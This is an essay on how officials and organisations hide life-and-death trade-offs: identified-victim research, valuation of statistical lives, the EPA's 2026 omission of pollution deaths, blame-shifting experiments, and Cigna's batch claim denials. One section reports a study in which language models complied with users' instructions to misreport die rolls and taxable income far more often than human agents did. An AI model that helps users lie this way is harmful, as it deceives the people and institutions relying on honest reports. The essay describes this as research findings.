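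The usual real example is Jessica McClure, an eighteen-month-old who was trapped in a Texas well for 58 hours in 1987. The public gave her family more than $700,000. Jenni and Loewenstein say that similar sums spent on preventive care could save hundreds of children. The comparison is a little unfair because, by their account, the money arrived in the months after her rescue and did not pay for it. But the donations do show how much people will give to one child they have seen on television.

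### What changes when people know the victim

Several things change at once when people know who is going to die. Jenni and Loewenstein separated four of them:

- Identity: people learn the victim's face, name and history.
- Certainty: the child in the well will die without help, whereas a worse hospital only raises many patients' chances of dying.
- Concentration: the child is one victim out of one person at risk, whereas the hospital's victims are a few among millions.
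- Timing: rescuers act after the accident, whereas legislators set a tax before anyone falls ill.

They wrote pairs of stories to test these differences one at a time, and asked 127 students and shoppers how important it was to act in each. 86 people rated the stories separately and 41 compared them side by side. Only concentration had a consistent effect. In the pair that tested it, one road programme would save all 25 people who died each year at a particular interchange, and the other would save 25 of the 50,000 who died on American roads. Among those who rated the programmes separately, 44 rated the interchange as more important and 13 the national programme. Among those who compared them side by side, and could see that each saved 25 lives, 21 thought the interchange more important and 3 the national programme. The rest of each group were indifferent.

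Certainty mattered to people who rated the stories separately but not to those who compared them. Describing the victim made no reliable difference. People who rated the stories separately slightly preferred to act before the harm was done, the opposite of what Schelling's example suggests.

Jenni and Loewenstein acknowledge that people may simply have assumed a programme that ends every death at one interchange is better designed or cheaper. In a second study, they asked visitors to Pittsburgh's airport about a footbridge that would save two pedestrians a year. Visitors rated its priority about 0.9 points higher on a ten-point scale when the two were described as half of the four deaths at that crossing than when they were described as two of 1,700 deaths in Pennsylvania. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

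If people respond more strongly to deaths concentrated in a small group, an official can influence their response by choosing which group to use when calculating the percentage who died. The region's 15 deaths are 60 per cent of its patients with kidney failure, or 0.0015 per cent of its million residents. Both figures are correct, but the second will worry far fewer people.

### Experiments with real money

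Schelling thought there was something special about a known victim, apart from the number of lives at stake. This is hard to test because any detail about a person, even a first name, may itself attract sympathy. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, avoided this problem by telling people nothing about the victim except that chance had already picked one.

In their laboratory game, 76 students each started with $10 in tokens. Half then drew a card that made them hand the tokens back, and each of the others could share with one of these losers. Some drew their loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it immediately afterwards. Those who drew the number first gave an average of $3.42, and those who drew it afterwards gave $2.12, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. In each version, roughly one in six gave nothing. The researchers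 assigned whole groups of ten to the same version, so a couple of unusually generous groups could account for some of the gap.

They found a smaller difference outside the laboratory. They paid 234 people around Pittsburgh $5 each to complete a survey, then invited them by letter to give some of the money towards a house for one of four needy families. People told that the charity had already chosen the family gave $2.93 on average, while those told it would choose later gave $2.33. Neither letter identified the family.

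The best-known experiment used a much stronger contrast. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave 121 people on a Pennsylvania campus $5 each and a request for donations from Save the Children. One version had a photograph and description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali facing hunger. The other gave statistics, such as the number of Ethiopians who needed food. On average, people gave $2.83 after reading about Rokia and $1.17 after reading the statistics.

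Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The lesson might have led them to give more to the many. Instead they gave less to Rokia:

| Request | No lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $1.36 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.26 |

In a later study with 159 people, Rokia alone raised $2.38, but only $1.43 when presented with the statistics. In another, people who had just done sums gave less to Rokia than people who had just described their feelings, and again the gifts to statistical victims did not change. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking weakens existing sympathy but does not create it. This would discourage anyone who hopes that public education will make voters care about deaths in a budget.

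### How strong the effect looks now

Later work suggests that the effect is much weaker than this. *The "identified victim" effect* (Kogut and Ritov, 2005) compared single victims with groups of eight and found that identification mattered mainly for single victims. Lee and Feeley's meta-analysis, *The identifiable victim effect*, combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means that identification explains a quarter of one per cent of the variation in helping. The typical gap is about a tenth of a standard deviation, whereas the gap between Rokia and the statistics was more than eight-tenths. The effect was reliable mainly in favourable conditions, such as when people saw a photograph of one poor child who was not to blame for needing help.

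Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia study in 2024 and found no support for the original result. They estimated that identification explained 0.0 per cent of the variation (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.3 per cent), according to the entry on *Sympathy and callousness* in FORRT's atlas of replications. Majumder, Tai and colleagues, in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024), repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 2,003 Americans online and found no difference between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one.

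These findings conflict less than they appear to. The meta-analysis's quarter of one per cent lies inside the replication's interval, so the true effect could be tiny but not zero. People answering online may also behave differently from people holding five dollar bills. But a name and a photograph probably add very little to what the average person gives, and the $2.83 is a poor basis for a theory of public policy.

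The effect of concentration may be more robust. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, found that people help less as the number of victims grows. This is somewhat different from whether 25 people out of 25 matter more than 25 out of 50,000. The direct evidence on that question comes mostly from small studies in the 1990s.

People did give to Jessica McClure's family, but the experiments leave out the days of suspense, the television coverage and the weeping parents. Known victims may get more help in public life because they or their families can ask for it, rather than because a stranger's photograph is especially moving.

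### The value of a statistical life

Officials who decide about statistical lives need some way to compare small risks with money. Suppose a filter would remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death for each of 100,000 people, and each of them would pay $100 for it. Together they would pay $10 million, and the filter would prevent one expected death. Economists therefore say that these people put the value of a statistical life at $10 million. Dividing one person's payment by the reduction in risk gives the same answer:

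$100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10,000,000

The $10 million figure in the example summarises what people will pay to reduce small risks, and it does not apply to large ones. Nobody in the example has agreed to die for that sum, or could necessarily raise it to stay alive. Jenni and Loewenstein note that people will pay more than ten times as much to avoid a 10 per cent chance of death as to avoid a 1 per cent chance, so the implied value of a life rises with the risk.

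Economists often infer the value of a statistical life from wages. If a job carries an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year and pays $1,000 more than a similar safe job, the workers who take it behave as if a statistical life were worth $10 million. Viscusi (2021), in *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices*, explains that American agencies generally use an average across broad groups of workers. Poor people typically have less to spend on safety, but using an average keeps agencies from valuing lives in a poor district below those in a rich one.

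The Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.2 million for 2023. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has long used $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, or about $11 million in 2023 prices. Both figures apply to a death at any age, so they are not directly comparable with NICE's threshold, which is a price for one year of healthy life.

The method can make a taboo trade-off look routine. A regulator who says that a life is worth $11 million invites the outrage that Tetlock measured, but one who says that people will pay $110 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death describes something like the purchase of a safer car. The two statements are arithmetically the same, but the second is more accurate because the regulator is buying a reduction in risk at the time of the decision.

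### Air-pollution deaths without a price

For decades the EPA justified air pollution rules by estimating how many early deaths a rule would prevent, multiplying that number by the value of a statistical life, and comparing the total with the cost to industry. In January 2026 it stopped doing this for ozone and for PM2.5, particles less than 2.5 microns across, which are linked to heart and lung disease.

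The change came in the economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines. EPA (2026) wrote that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and that it would count only emissions until it was confident enough in its models to put a dollar value on their effects. The agency stopped applying any value to deaths from these two pollutants, but did not lower the value of a statistical life itself. Joselow (2026) reported in *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* that internal documents showed the agency planned to do the same when regulating industry in future.

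Some of the agency's reasons deserve consideration, but they are reasons to publish a wide range of estimates. The agency had often relied on an average dollar benefit for each ton of pollution removed, although a ton released upwind of a city does more harm than a ton released over a desert. Scientists also know less about harm at low concentrations, which matter more as the air gets cleaner. The agency itself objected to its past use of single figures "instead of just ranges".

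The EPA treated uncertainty about costs differently. It had to guess how many large, efficient turbines companies would build under a looser limit, and assumed two to four every five years. It said it had probably overestimated the cost of pollution controls for each affected turbine, but still published costs in dollars to three significant figures, including $19.4 million for the stricter parts of the rule at a 3 per cent discount rate.

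Because the EPA reported only tons, a reader cannot tell how the rule will affect anyone's health. Its yearly figures to 2032 show that emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, would fall by a total of 765 tons if companies built the smaller number of efficient turbines and rise by 220 tons if they built the larger number. In the second case, companies would save about $87 million. Whether that saving justifies the extra pollution depends on how many people 220 tons would harm, which may be hardly any, but the EPA did not give a number.

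Reilly (2026), in *EPA drops consideration of life-saving impacts from air pollution rule*, called the omission "a major break from precedent". The title of the analysis also changed, from *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2024) for the 2024 proposal to economic impact analysis for the version that followed.

The EPA told reporters that it remained committed to protecting people's health but "will not be monetizing the impacts at this time" (Carrier Management, 2026). In May its head, Lee Zeldin, told members of Congress that the agency was developing a better number to replace an "arbitrary" one, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Crafting New Way to Tally Health Benefit Costs, Zeldin Says* (2026). The omission will be temporary if that number appears soon; otherwise, the agency will keep reporting companies' costs in dollars and leaving out the deaths.

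### Does a missing price hide more than a stated one?

A rule might cost industry $50 million a year and prevent 10 deaths. If an agency publishes both figures and values a life at $11 million, readers can see that rejecting the rule means giving up $110 million of benefits to save $50 million. If it publishes both figures but puts no dollar value on a life, readers can still work out that the rule costs $5 million for each death prevented, which many will think is cheap. But if it publishes only the tons of pollution, readers need models of the atmosphere and of disease to estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent.

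So leaving out the deaths conceals much more than leaving out their price. The EPA left out both in the turbine analysis, although most of the argument was about the price. Public Citizen, a campaign group, said the agency was in effect treating early deaths as having no dollar value, and Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026) quotes a New York Times headline that put the new value of human life at "Zero Dollars". The headline is unfair to the agency's stated position, but deaths with no dollar value do count as zero in the total.

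A stated price can also obscure the lives at stake, since a reader who sees "$110 million in health benefits" may not know that most of the sum represents 10 people's lives. A price does not always help the side that wants to save lives, either. In 2026 the EPA repealed its 2024 limits on toxic pollution from coal plants. Inside Climate News' *Without Weighing Costs to Public Health, EPA Rolls Back Air Pollution Standards* reports that in 2024 the agency had estimated the limits' benefits at $300 million for health and $130 million for the climate, against costs of $860 million. On those figures, a published price would have helped the case for repeal.

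The January omission was a poor disguise at first because journalists noticed it immediately. It may work better with repetition, since later analyses that leave out deaths probably won't be news.

Outsiders can fill some of the gap. In November 2026 Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimated that several completed and proposed rollbacks of vehicle and power-plant standards would cause 95,000 premature deaths between 2032 and 2050, or about 5,000 a year. For the power-plant repeal alone, it valued the lost health benefits at more than twice the savings the EPA claimed. But an outside estimate does not oblige an official to explain why she rejected a rule.

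### Deciding before anyone can object

The region's finance officer sets the number of dialysis machines in March, before there is a rejected patient to object. At that point each resident has about a 15 in a million chance of dying for lack of a machine, and few people would attend a meeting over such a small risk. She can therefore keep the trade-off out of sight without lying or keeping a secret.

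This way of hiding the trade-off would work even if people cared equally about known and unknown victims, because unknown victims cannot call a newspaper or sue.

The parents of Jamie Fiske showed how much difference that makes. In 1982 she was a baby in Massachusetts with a fatal liver disease, and no hospital in the state performed liver transplants. Havighurst and King describe in *Liver Transplantation in Massachusetts* how her father appealed to the country for a liver and money. She had the operation in Minnesota that November. Her insurer did not cover the procedure, but eventually paid because an employee had mistakenly promised that it would. Boston's leading hospitals then asked to start performing transplants, other patients came forward, and the state appointed a task force.

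The task force estimated that transplants would cost $238,800 for each patient who survived a year. It recommended two small programmes, and said that hospitals should pay for them within their existing spending limits. The state was responding to the case of a known baby, but a hospital that took part would have to use any surplus or cut something else, and nobody would know which patients had lost by it. The task force said it was not the right body to judge whether society should support such transplants at all, and asked for another committee to do so.

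Dialysis patients and babies with liver disease do eventually become known. The economist Kip Viscusi argued in 1992 that, since all victims are identified at some point, a society that values known victims more highly should reconsider how it values statistical ones. Victims of air pollution are only partly identified. If a rollback causes 5,000 extra deaths in a year, each of those people has a name, but their doctors will record heart attacks, strokes and lung disease, and nobody will be able to tell them apart from the many others who would have died of the same causes anyway. No scandal about a particular victim can expose the decision, so the public may learn of it only through a published estimate.

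Somebody has to decide in advance how many machines to buy, so setting a budget early does not in itself disguise the trade-off. The officer disguises it by leaving out the expected deaths.

### Should known victims come first?

Schelling did not think it irrational to spend more on known victims. In the economist Robert Frank's summary of the argument, quoted by Econlib, a community may spend millions to rescue a trapped miner but refuse to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. Schelling held that the community values the two purchases differently because accepting a small risk of a crash is quite unlike abandoning a person in distress. The rescue also assures everyone else that their neighbours would try to rescue them too.

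That assurance is expensive, because if the rescue costs $2 million, the same money would buy ten guardrails and save about ten lives a year. A defender of the rescue can reply that the miner has a far stronger claim than any single driver, since he will certainly die without help and each driver faces only a tiny risk. On this view, officials should compare people's claims one at a time instead of adding up small ones. But the guardrails are worth buying only because about ten drivers would otherwise die each year, and each of them would lose as much as the miner.

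Viscusi asks what people would choose before they knew their own position. In a town where anyone might turn out to be the miner or one of the drivers, each resident has a better chance of survival if the town spends the money on guardrails. Residents might still pay something to live in a place that does not abandon people underground, but they would want a limit, probably a lower one than people set during a televised rescue.

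Jenni and Loewenstein point out that whether the preference is defensible also depends on its cause. If people favour known victims because they have seen them on the news, a policy that follows this preference lets editors' choices of story determine how public money is spent. The concentration of deaths within one group is a better reason in some cases, since a disease that wipes out a village destroys something that the same number of scattered deaths would not. In other cases, the deaths seem concentrated only because of how the victims are described. If a vaccine will kill ten people, it should not matter whether they share an undetected sensitivity or are simply unlucky.

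Small and colleagues offer a practical defence for charities. Money spent on one famous child could save more lives elsewhere, but people might not give it at all without the child. The replications weaken this argument, because a photograph may raise little extra money. The argument is even weaker for a government, which collects taxes whether or not anybody feels sympathy.

The case for favouring known people is strongest for rescuers at a mine, who would have to walk away from a trapped miner they can hear. It is weakest for officials setting a budget. Often, the only reason an official doesn't know who the victims are is that she made her decision before finding out. If known victims have a stronger claim, she can keep the claims on her budget weak by deciding early and never asking which residents have failing kidneys.

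## Experiments on passing hard choices to other people and to machines

An official who cannot avoid a hard choice by making it early can still hand it to someone else. Experimenters have tested whether people hand off decisions that might bring them blame, and whether doing so protects them. More recent experiments have tested whether handing a decision to a machine deflects blame as well as handing it to a person.

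### A drug that kills some and saves more

Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims*, asked people to play regulators at the US Food and Drug Administration and judge an anti-clotting drug. The drug would save 300, 600 or 900 people, while its side effects would kill nobody, 100 people or 300. Nobody could tell in advance who would live or die. Some participants were told the drug was already on sale, and others that it was still banned. Some decided anonymously, while others knew they would have to answer for the decision in public.

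Participants who had to answer in public were especially unwilling to let a dangerous drug onto the market. Many wanted to put the decision off for a year, the longest delay allowed, although Fiske and Tetlock note that the researchers had told participants there was almost no chance of a safer drug appearing in that time. These participants were also eager to refer the decision to a fictitious Agency for Cost Benefit Analysis. The referral would not have removed the trade-off, since a cost-benefit analysis is the calculation they did not want to make themselves.

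If a drug would save 900 people and kill 100, keeping it off the market leads to 800 more deaths than approving it. But the families of the 100 can blame the regulator who approved the drug, while the 900 who die without it may never learn that it would have saved them. Tetlock and Boettger think that regulators' fear of such blame reinforces loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

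Referring a difficult question to specialists can also be sensible, but ignorance cannot be the whole explanation, because the anonymous participants knew no more about drugs than the accountable ones and were less eager to refer the decision. The accountable participants reasoned about the problem in more complex ways than the anonymous ones, but still tried to avoid deciding it.

### Delegating an unfair division

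The people playing regulators never found out whether a referral would have protected them. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured that protection in money in *Shifting the Blame*. They put students in Zurich into groups of four, with 20 points to divide, each worth about $2.40. One student, the dictator, could either give everyone five points or keep nine, give nine to a second student and leave one each for the other two, the receivers. In some groups, the dictator could also pass the decision to the second student, who gained equally from the unfair split. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

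In another version, the dictator could pass the decision to a computerised die, which had a 40 per cent chance of choosing the unfair split. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

| Who chose the unfair split | Points taken from the dictator | Points taken from the second student |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator, who could have passed it to the second student | 4.27 | 0.75 |
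| The second student, after the dictator passed it on | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator, who could have passed it to the die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after the dictator passed it on | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Passing the decision to another student cut the dictator's punishment by more than two-thirds, although he could have guaranteed a fair split by choosing it himself. Passing it to the die cut his punishment by about a third. Dictators seem to have anticipated this, since 56 per cent passed the decision to the second student when receivers could punish, compared with 17 per cent when they could not. Delegating to the student was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points after punishment, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

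Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that people divide blame according to how much each person raised the chance of the bad outcome. In their experiment, the chance of an unfair split was 39 per cent before anyone moved. It rose to 40 per cent when a dictator delegated, because 8 of the 20 students who received the decision chose the unfair split, and to 100 per cent when a delegate made that choice. By this measure, the dictator caused about 1 of the 61 percentage points and should have received about 2 per cent of the pair's total punishment, but receivers gave him about 25 per cent. The measure predicted punishment better than rivals based on inequality or intentions, though with these frequencies it overstates how well delegating protected the dictator from punishment.

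When groups played ten rounds with changing partners, receivers did not begin to punish dictators more for delegating, and dictators delegated more often, rising from 53 per cent of the time in the first five rounds to 66 per cent in the last five. Some businesses openly sell the same protection from blame. Bartling and Fischbacher quote a consulting firm, the McShane Group, which advertised that an interim executive could make unpopular decisions and then leave, so that the permanent boss would start "untainted by any residual negative feelings".

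The second student in Zurich could have chosen the fair split. *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (Oexl, 2013) reports a version in which delegating ruled out a fair result, so the intermediary could only choose between two unfair ones. The dictator still escaped some of the punishment by delegating, and receivers punished the intermediary more than they did when the dictator chose an unfair result directly. They did not punish the intermediary more when the intermediary only started a random draw.

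A committee that picks 10 of the region's 25 dialysis patients for treatment is in much the same position as that intermediary, because it can decide which 15 people go without treatment but cannot buy another machine. Oexl's result suggests that residents would blame the committee for deaths that the budget made unavoidable, and that its members would be blamed less if they held a lottery.

Delegation can also make the outcome more selfish. In three experiments, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, had people repeatedly either decide how much money to share with a recipient or hire an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people tended to pick the agents who would give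 away the least. Someone who hires such an agent never has to decide to give nothing himself, and the agent can feel that he is carrying out orders.

In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott let decision-makers keep the decision but use a spokesperson to announce it. Where there was room for shifting blame, recipients of an unfair share punished both people more often and more heavily than when the decision-maker announced it in person. They trace the extra punishment to the way spokespeople delivered the news. So an official benefits from giving away a decision, or appearing to, but may be punished more if she sends someone else to explain a decision she obviously made herself.

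### Cheating through a machine

Finding someone to act selfishly on another person's behalf takes some effort, because people sometimes refuse. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported. An honest report of all ten earned 35 cents, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

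In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or used one of three methods to instruct a simple program to report them. The second study let its 801 participants choose whether to delegate, and the results were almost the same.

| How the rolls were reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Type in each number | 95% |
| By fixed rules | State which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
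| By training | Choose an honest, partly honest or dishonest set of examples | about 50% |
| By a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by what people must admit to themselves. Someone who writes a rule to report every 2 as a 6 knows that she is lying, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit has only expressed a preference, and the program generates the lie. The dial resembles the promise of dialysis for every patient for whom it is "appropriate", because in both cases a vague instruction leaves the objectionable part to someone or something else.

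The 15 per cent figure is close to what chance would produce. The dial had seven settings and the researchers counted only the most accurate one as honest, so people turning it at random would have looked honest about 14 per cent of the time. But random turning cannot explain the whole result, because only one in seven people would then have chosen the most profitable setting. Between a third and a half did, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. The order of the interfaces is more reliable than the exact gap between them.

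Later studies used written instructions, which let researchers compare machines with people. About a quarter of the instructions for the die task were to cheat to some degree, whether they went to a person or a language model. A second task involved reporting income subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. On average, participants told machines to declare 82.9 per cent of the income and people to declare 85.0 per cent.

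The machines followed instructions to cheat far more often than the people did. When asked to cheat fully on the die rolls, 42 per cent of the human agents complied, even though refusing lost them money, compared with 93 per cent of the machines. In the tax task the figures were 26 and 61 per cent. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best at stopping the machines. Newer models have since replaced the four tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so the rates of compliance may well have changed. The results for the dial do not depend on how good the models are, because that program simply followed its setting.

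These participants faced no punishment and had only a few cents at stake, so they were protecting their own view of themselves. Delegation to machines does not always make people behave worse, as the title of *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* indicates. In a collective risk dilemma, members of a group must each contribute money to avoid a loss that would hurt them all. A person who must commit a program to a plan in advance may choose a more cooperative plan than she would follow while playing. Her behavior probably depends more on what she can leave unsaid in her instructions than on whether the agent is a machine.

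### When the machine gets it wrong

Lufthansa's fares on German routes rose sharply in 2017 after a rival airline went bankrupt. The company blamed its automated booking system, and the head of the federal cartel office replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether they can avoid blame this way.

In one experiment, 149 people at a German university solved logic puzzles. Each participant then chose whether her own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's pay. For half of them, the agent was another participant, and for the rest it was a program that made mistakes as often as the participants did. Participants could then raise or cut each other's pay by up to 40 units, worth €4.

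After a failure, participants gave an average of 8.53 units to somebody who had relied on her own work and 12.96 to somebody who had relied on the machine, a difference worth only 44 cents that narrowly passed the usual statistical test. With a human agent, the averages were 7.29 and 8.26, a difference that could easily be chance. These results suggest that delegating to a machine brought forgiveness and delegating to a person did not, but Feier and colleagues tested each difference separately, which does not establish that delegating to a machine brought more forgiveness than delegating to a person.

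In Zurich, by contrast, delegating to a person protected the delegator much better than delegating to a die. This is probably because the second student in Zurich chose to be greedy, which gave receivers somebody else to be angry with, whereas the agents in the German experiment only made honest mistakes. Delegating to a human may therefore offer more protection when the decision is unfair, and delegating to a machine may offer more when the decision is a mistake.

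In other experiments, people placed more blame on a person who worked with a machine. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, asked about 1,800 people in four studies to consider a bank employee who processed loans with a partner. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't indicate which partner was at fault. Participants rated the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible on a 100-point scale when the partner was an AI system than when it was a person.

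Participants who imagined being the employee themselves also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI. In the first study, they rated their own responsibility at 47.81 with an AI partner and 40.81 with a human one. Nyilasy and colleagues found that people saw the AI as having less autonomy, or freedom to act otherwise, and so attributed the decision to the human. The gap in responsibility was nearly as large for a filing error as for irresponsible lending. But the researchers did not register their predictions in advance, and participants only read about a bank.

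The two sets of findings are compatible if blame depends on whether the person stays involved in the work. The participant in the German experiment had nothing more to do with the task after handing it over, while the bank employee kept working beside the machine. If both results hold up, a manager who buys a system and steps back will be blamed somewhat less for its mistakes, while the clerk who uses it every day will be blamed more.

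Blame may also depend on who takes the final step. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a person and an AI system that together stole money by hacking banks. When one set the general aim and the other decided how to meet it, participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking, human or machine. People may therefore see an employee who carries out a machine's recommendation as the one who acted.

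The wider evidence is mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) contrasts two findings about cars. In one study, people blamed an automated driver less than a human driver when the two shared control and both made a mistake. Another team found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation it tested. The paper also describes a study of real AI failures in which people thought the AI had acted more wrongly, but did not extend this judgment to the company, programmers or users behind it.

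### Moral crumple zones

In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a complex system fails, despite having had little control over it. The phrase refers to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers, but here the person protects the system and those who built it.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Investigators and the press treated the pilots as the main cause. The autopilot had not malfunctioned in any way its certification recognised, so, as Elish argued, the pilot was the only remaining part of the system that could have malfunctioned. The paper makes the same point about the human driver in Uber's self-driving car crash. It also describes a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot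 recommends drugs that are dangerous together and she misses it, people blame her rather than the chatbot.

These cases show who was blamed, but they cannot show that the blame was undeserved, because a pilot or a nurse may have had a real chance to prevent the harm. To identify a moral crumple zone, researchers have to establish how much control the person had, which they can set directly in an experiment.

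*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone got into trouble and the overseer had seven seconds to choose how to save it. The screen always listed six actions, but an AI system blocked any it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. Overseers could also reject all the actions. In the last video, the drone crashed whatever they did.

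People with only one available action felt much less responsible for the crash than the others did. They also felt they had done less to cause it and understood less. Those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six. But the group with one action made better decisions in the first nine videos, when the AI's recommendation was always right.

Overseers given a single option could refuse it, but did so in only 22 of 700 decisions. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice, because rejecting the recommendation could not save the drone. They warn that designers might leave overseers a few options just to keep them feeling responsible. An AI that offered one sensible and one absurd action would give the overseer no more power than an AI that offered only the sensible one.

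It is unclear whether overseers who felt less responsible held anyone or anything else more responsible. Their ratings of the developer did not differ between the groups. The study's summary reports no change for the AI either, although the study's results include a statistically significant difference between the groups with one and six options. The experiment also did not ask outsiders whom they blamed. Oexl's finding about a powerless intermediary suggests that outsiders might still blame an overseer who no longer blamed herself, but that intermediary acted for a person, not a machine.

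### Dislike of machines making moral decisions

If machines absorb some blame, organisations may have a reason to announce that a machine decides, but many people do not want machines to decide. In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray reported nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, even when the decisions turned out well. People thought machines could neither fully think nor feel. They minded less when the machine only advised a human.

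Feier and colleagues describe an experiment from the same year in which people were reluctant to give a machine a task that affected other people's money. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the reluctance. Later work that Nyilasy and colleagues cite found that people expect an AI to maximise statistical results without noticing what is morally at stake. The worry is reasonable for a program that ranks dialysis patients, but it applies equally to a committee that ranks them by points.

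The dislike is weaker in what people do than in what they say. In the German experiment, 56 per cent of participants let the machine determine somebody else's pay, compared with 46 per cent who let another person do so, a difference that could be due to chance. When Köbis and colleagues allowed participants to delegate, about half did. In their later studies, 74 per cent said they would rather do the task themselves in future, but by then they had tried both human and machine agents, so the preference was not a response to machines alone. All these tasks were trivial compared with choosing who gets dialysis. Most of the studies also predate the language models people now use every day, and familiarity may have changed people's attitudes.

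People can dislike having a machine make a decision and still be less angry when it decides badly. Bigman and others, cited by Feier and colleagues, found that discrimination by an algorithm caused less outrage than the same discrimination by a person. People express the dislike mainly before the decision, when they ask who should make it, and become more lenient afterwards, when they look for somebody to punish.

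### Why a human name might stay on the decision

If the hospital announces that the computer decides how to rank the region's 25 patients, residents will object. If the hospital has the medical director sign each list, the computer becomes an adviser, which people mind less. When a patient dies and the ranking turns out to be wrong, residents will probably see the director as the one who was free to decide. The hospital's managers, who chose the system and gave her ten minutes to review its list, will get less of the blame.

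The director has reasons to refuse this role, but she may not notice them. If the system leaves her only one acceptable option, she may feel, like the drone overseers, that she is not really responsible, and so have less reason to protest. Her signature would then satisfy the public beforehand and protect the managers afterwards, even if it changed no decision.

None of these experiments tests that whole sequence. Feier and colleagues come closest, because they measured both the leniency and whether people took advantage of it. Their participants did not delegate significantly more often to the machine than to a person, but the number of mistakes they thought they had made themselves did predict delegation. However, each participant decided only once, whereas the Zurich dictators delegated more as they gained experience, and an organisation that makes thousands of decisions has more chances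 to learn. An organisation may also have an innocent reason for keeping a human name, since a director with enough time and power may catch mistakes. The experiments do not show how much time reviewers get in real organisations, and whether such delegation could be justified is a moral question.

A direct test would let managers choose among a human decision, an openly disclosed machine decision, and a machine decision that a human signs. The experimenter would vary how much power the signer had and tell outsiders about it only in some cases. If blame-shifting and dislike of machines together explain why a human name stays on machine decisions, managers should choose the signature more often when outsiders can punish them. They should also choose it when the signer cannot change the decision, unless outsiders know that. If managers dropped the powerless signer and kept the powerful one, they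 more likely wanted somebody to catch the machine's mistakes.

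## Deployed AI systems in which a person formally decides

Some American health insurers already use a system much like the one in which the region's medical director signs a ranked list. A computer program marks a claim for refusal, a doctor who works for the insurer signs the refusal, and the patient receives a letter with the doctor's name on it. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, which gives insurers a reason to keep the doctor. Journalists have obtained internal records from one insurer, and a court has ordered another to hand over its records, so outsiders can begin to see how much these doctors decide.

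### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. More than a decade ago it drew up a list, eventually called PxDx (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), of the tests and procedures it would pay for with each diagnosis. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported from company documents and interviews with former staff that a program picked out claims that did not match the list. Medical directors, the doctors who review claims, then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

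According to the documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would have taken about 40 hours at that average speed. At five minutes per claim, it would have taken more than 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

The system made it cheaper for Cigna to deny small claims. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without checking them. In 2014, its officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the system's list. They estimated that Cigna would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million. They acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create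 a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

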